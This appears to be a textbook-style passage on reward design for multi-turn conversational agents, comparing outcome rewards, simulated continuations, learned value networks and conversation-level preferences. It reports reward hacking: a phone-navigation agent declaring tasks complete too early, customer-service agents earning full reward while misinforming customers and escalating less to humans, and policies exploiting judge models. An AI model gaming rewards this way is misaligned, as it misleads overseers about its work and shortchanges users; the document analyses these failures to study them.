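In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained customer-service agents that talk to a customer and use tools to read and change a company's database. Developers of such agents often also reward intermediate steps, such as a correctly formatted tool call, the expected choice of tool, or the share of calls that run without an error. Zhao and colleagues instead rewarded only the outcome, giving 1 if the agent completed the task in line with its instructions and 0 otherwise.

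They give two reasons for rewarding only the outcome. The reward does not depend on the path taken, so the agent can ask its questions and call its tools in any order that works. It also leaves less to exploit, because a well-formatted tool call earns nothing unless the task gets done.

The agents were Qwen3 language models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, first trained to imitate about 2,000 example conversations. They then trained on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from TAU1-Bench, a benchmark of customer service conversations. GPT-4o played the customer, and each conversation was limited to 30 turns. Training ran each task eight times and compared each run's reward with the average of the eight.

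An all-or-nothing reward is a noisy guide to any single turn, and an agent needs some early successes to learn from it. If an agent completes a task 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail 66% of the time, and the agent learns nothing from eight identical rewards. The imitation phase made early successes more likely. The table shows success rates for the largest model.

| Test | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
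|---|---|---|---|
| TAU1 retail | 47.6% | 58.9% | 72.6% |
| TAU1 airline | 18.5% | 36.0% | 46.5% |
| TAU2 retail | 50.2% | 58.2% | 67.3% |
| TAU2 airline | 23.5% | 31.1% | 45.4% |
| TAU2 telecom | 24.8% | 19.3% | 28.3% |

Zhao and colleagues trained on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, the same numbers as in TAU1-Bench's test set, so the agent had probably practised the tasks behind the first two rows. TAU2-Bench revises those two domains and adds telecom, which makes telecom the fairest test. On telecom, the agent gained 9 points over imitation but only 3.5 over the original model. Zhao and colleagues also didn't train an agent on intermediate rewards for comparison, so they didn't test their two reasons.

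TAU1-Bench normally requires the agent to change the database correctly and to tell the customer certain facts, such as how many items are in stock. Zhao and colleagues dropped the second requirement from the training reward because it interfered with learning to use the tools. An agent that changed the database correctly would therefore have earned the full reward even if it misinformed the customer.

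The agents also handed fewer customers over to a human as training went on. Zhao and colleagues count this as efficiency, but a failed attempt earns 0, so an agent that can't complete a task loses nothing by carrying on instead of getting help.

### A late reward that an agent exploited

Moving the reward to the end does not by itself prevent exploitation. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes agents that navigate a simulated phone. The agent receives an image of the current screen and either clicks an icon, which opens another screen, or declares the task complete. The stated reward is 1 for reaching the target screen and 0 otherwise.

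In one run, the agent's outputs became much shorter early in training while its reward climbed quickly. It had learned to declare the task complete too soon instead of working out which icons to click. According to the paper, the reward depended mainly on the output of the last turn, and successful sessions normally ended with "complete", so that action became a shortcut to reward. After the researchers narrowed the action space to mostly clicks, output length stayed stable and the reward rose gradually.

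A reward based on which screen the agent had reached would give it nothing for stopping early. The reward in the run that went wrong therefore probably depended at least partly on the form of the last output, though the paper doesn't give the exact formula.

MUA-RL's database check protects its reward from exploitation, but only as far as the check extends. Giving a reward late in the conversation is not enough. The Cambridge success predictor's reward and the thumbs-up for a false booking also came late, and a policy could earn both without doing the job.

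The repaired agent's results show roughly what an end reward adds. In 2,162 navigation tasks, it reached the target on the first attempt 17.5% of the time, compared with 17.2% for an agent rewarded separately for each correct click, which is no detectable difference. With five attempts per task, the figures were 25.2% and 22.3%. The repaired agent's advantage was largest on the longest routes, where matching a reference path click by click helps least in recovering from a wrong turn.

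### Scoring a reply by simulating what follows

Many conversations have no result that a program can check at the end, and long ones make a single final reward noisy. Three groups have tried to keep a score for every reply while basing it on where the reply leads. Each estimates some version of the value of reply *a* in state *s*, which is the expected return if the policy gives that reply and then carries on as usual:

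$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\big]$$

A score that looks only at the reply itself, or at the reward that arrives immediately after it, is called myopic.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, estimate the value by simulation, much as SAVOIR did for its Shapley values. For each candidate reply, a language model playing the user continues the conversation with the assistant for up to two more turns. The program does this three times and averages the scores of the resulting conversations:

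$$\text{score}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{continuations}}\big[\,S - \min(\lambda N,\,1) + J\,\big]$$

*S* measures success at the task, such as whether the code passes its tests. *N* is the number of tokens the user has to read or write, and *J* is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was.

Wu and colleagues compared the trained assistant, a model with 8 billion parameters, with a baseline, which was the same model before training, prompted to ask clarifying questions. Training raised the share of correct answers in mathematics from 12.5% to 16.5%, and the share of code passing its tests from 11.0% to 13.0%. A judge model's rating for interactivity rose much more, from 46 to 60 out of 100 in mathematics and from 34 to 52 in coding.

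A policy can exploit both the simulator and the judge. Wu and colleagues instructed the simulated user to make vague or incomplete requests early on, which makes clarifying questions more valuable than they would be with a user who asks clearly. Their interactivity rubric gives the top score for asking all the relevant questions. If the training judge followed a similar rubric, the policy could raise *J* by asking more such questions.

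On a separate set of questions, the trained assistant asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%. As a side effect, it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

People still preferred the trained assistant. In a study with 201 participants, each of whom wrote a document with one of three assistants, the training raised satisfaction by 17.6%, and people finished 10.4% faster than with the original model. This is good evidence that the reward captured something real users value, at least for writing tasks where they start with only a rough idea. One participant complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

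### Learning the value from past conversations

Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, do without a simulator during training. Their method, IterPO, suits a company that releases an assistant, collects a batch of conversations with known outcomes, and retrains. Each round has three steps:

1. The current policy holds a batch of conversations, and the program computes the return from every turn.
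2. A network learns to predict that return from the conversation so far and the reply.
3. The policy trains on single replies, with the network's prediction as the reward.

With squared error, the second and third steps are

$$\hat Q = \arg\min_{Q} \sum_t \big(Q(s_t,a_t) - G_t\big)^2, \qquad \pi' = \arg\max_{\mu}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[\hat Q(s,a)\big]$$

If the predictions were exact, improving single replies would improve whole conversations. Suppose the new policy chooses only the first reply and the old policy chooses the rest. The expected return is at least as high as before, because the first reply's value is at least as high on average. The same argument then applies to the second reply, the third, and so on.

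The value network is where an exploitable estimator comes back in. Suppose its predictions are off by up to ε. It can overrate a bad reply by ε and underrate a good one by ε, and this can happen at every turn. Jiang and colleagues prove that, even if training finds the policy with the highest predicted value, that policy can be worse than the old one by as much as

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

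The experiments used a discount factor of 0.9, so an error of 0.02 allows a loss of up to 0.4. This worst-case loss is large compared with the returns in the experiments.

Those experiments covered six negotiation games between two language models. A program computed the outcome of each game, such as the sale price as a share of the asking price. The myopic agent in the table learned only from the reward given right after each reply, so most replies before the deal received no reward.

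| Game | Original model | Myopic reward | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job offer with five issues | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Project with five issues | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

In five of the six games, IterPO had the highest return of the eight policies tested. Its lead over the myopic agent is clear in the project game, where it exceeds four standard errors, and is about two standard errors in the game of dividing books, hats and balls. The other differences could be due to chance, since each figure averages only three runs. In some games, the agent also learned to give way on issues worth little to it in exchange for ones worth more, though nobody had rewarded that tactic directly.

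IterPO's success is a little surprising because it labels every reply based on the final result, and in SOTOPIA-RL, labelling every utterance with the final score made the agent worse. However, IterPO refits its network to the current policy's conversations in each round, and its outcomes come from a program rather than a judge model. Either difference could explain why it worked.

Like GDPL's adversarial training, refitting can correct an overrated reply in the next round, but users keep receiving that reply until then. If a policy nearly always says the same thing, its conversations also contain little evidence about the alternatives. Jiang and colleagues suggest varying the tone and length of the assistant's replies while collecting data, but the conversations then come from a different policy, so the returns need correcting. They have not yet tried the method with real users.

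### Comparing whole conversations

Some conversation outcomes are easier to compare than to score. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that a rater can't tell whether a clarifying question was better than a direct answer without seeing how the user reacts and what the system does next. They therefore train on preferences between two finished conversations.

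A preference model learns to estimate *P*, the probability that a rater prefers one finished conversation to another. The value of a reply is then the chance that the conversation it leads to beats one from the current policy, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy over the remaining turns:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[P(\text{conversation} \succ \pi) - \alpha \sum_{k=t}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)[s_k] \;\Big|\; s_t, a_t\Big]$$

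Each update multiplies a blend of the reference policy and the current one by the exponential of this value:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)^{\alpha\eta}\;\pi(a\mid s)^{1-\alpha\eta}\;e^{\eta Q(s,a)}$$

The step size η sets how far each update moves the policy. The formula resembles the one for the best policy under KL-control, except that the value changes as the policy does. Shani and colleagues proved that if the values are exact, the updates converge to a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, once the KL penalties are included.

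They tested the method on a small language model playing a teacher, which did not know at the start how its simulated student preferred to learn. Gemini Ultra judged the lessons by comparing them. When the teacher model had 3 billion parameters, the best version of the method won 95% of comparisons against a policy trained on ratings of single replies and 86% against one trained on a Bradley–Terry reward for whole conversations.

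In another test, the judge compared two possible replies after reading how each conversation continued. A policy trained on those comparisons won 48.5% of the time against the one trained on immediate ratings, so looking ahead was not enough on its own. Shani and colleagues point out that the continuations came from the starting policy, so the estimates became outdated as training changed the policy. IterPO's refitting is meant to avoid this.

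The judge is the weak point of this evaluation. The result makes it unlikely that the policy merely exploited the small preference model, but the policy could still have exploited Gemini Ultra, which supplied both the training preferences and the final verdicts. The judge's instructions also defined a good lesson by qualities such as enthusiasm and participation, not by whether the student understood the topic, so a teacher could win every comparison without teaching anything.

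Ordinary preference data would be a poor substitute. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that common datasets contain mostly single replies, or conversations that differ only in the final turn. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two conversations' scores, so anything the reward model adds for a shared history cancels out. The comparison then contains no information about how good the earlier turns were. This may be one reason the counselling reward model did not penalise a policy that kept opening with "Okay".

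Li and colleagues made pairs of conversations that differ over several turns. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro continue the same conversation twice, in one version answering a slightly altered form of each user message, so that its replies were fluent but missed the point. They then trained a reward model on 31,000 such pairs and 73,000 ordinary ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred three-turn conversations whose replies the new reward model had selected, and the reward model's accuracy on a standard test of mostly single replies rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. But the judge had also written the new pairs, and nobody trained a policy against the new reward model to see whether it was harder to exploit.

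### A clarifying question under two kinds of score

In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the two kinds of score disagree. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately writes code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't want. The trained assistant first asks about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the code higher, but scores based on simulated continuations were much higher for the question, which led to code that passed all its tests.

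Suppose a vague request like this has the following averages, and the consequence-based score is the chance of success minus 0.05 per turn.

| Request | Reply | Immediate score | Chance of success | Turns needed | Consequence-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Writes code | 0.8 | 40% | 4 | 0.20 |
| Vague | Asks first | 0.3 | 70% | 3 | 0.55 |
| Clear | Writes code | 0.8 | 90% | 1 | 0.85 |
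| Clear | Asks first | 0.3 | 90% | 2 | 0.80 |

Training on the immediate score teaches the policy never to ask clarifying questions. Adding up the immediate scores over the session doesn't help. If every reply containing code scores 0.8 and a question scores 0.3, answering a vague request with code and correcting it over four replies totals 3.2, while a question followed by two replies with code totals 1.9. The consequence-based score favours asking when the request is vague and answering when it is clear.

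If the policy can't tell which kind of request it has, and a share *q* of requests are vague, asking pays when

$$0.35\,q > 0.05\,(1-q), \quad \text{that is, when } q > 12.5\%$$

A simulator whose users are nearly always vague would therefore train the policy to ask every time. If only 5% of real users were vague, always asking would lower the average score by 0.03. A judge model that added 0.1 for an engaging question would have a similar effect, because asking would then score 0.90 on a clear request, while answering would score 0.85.
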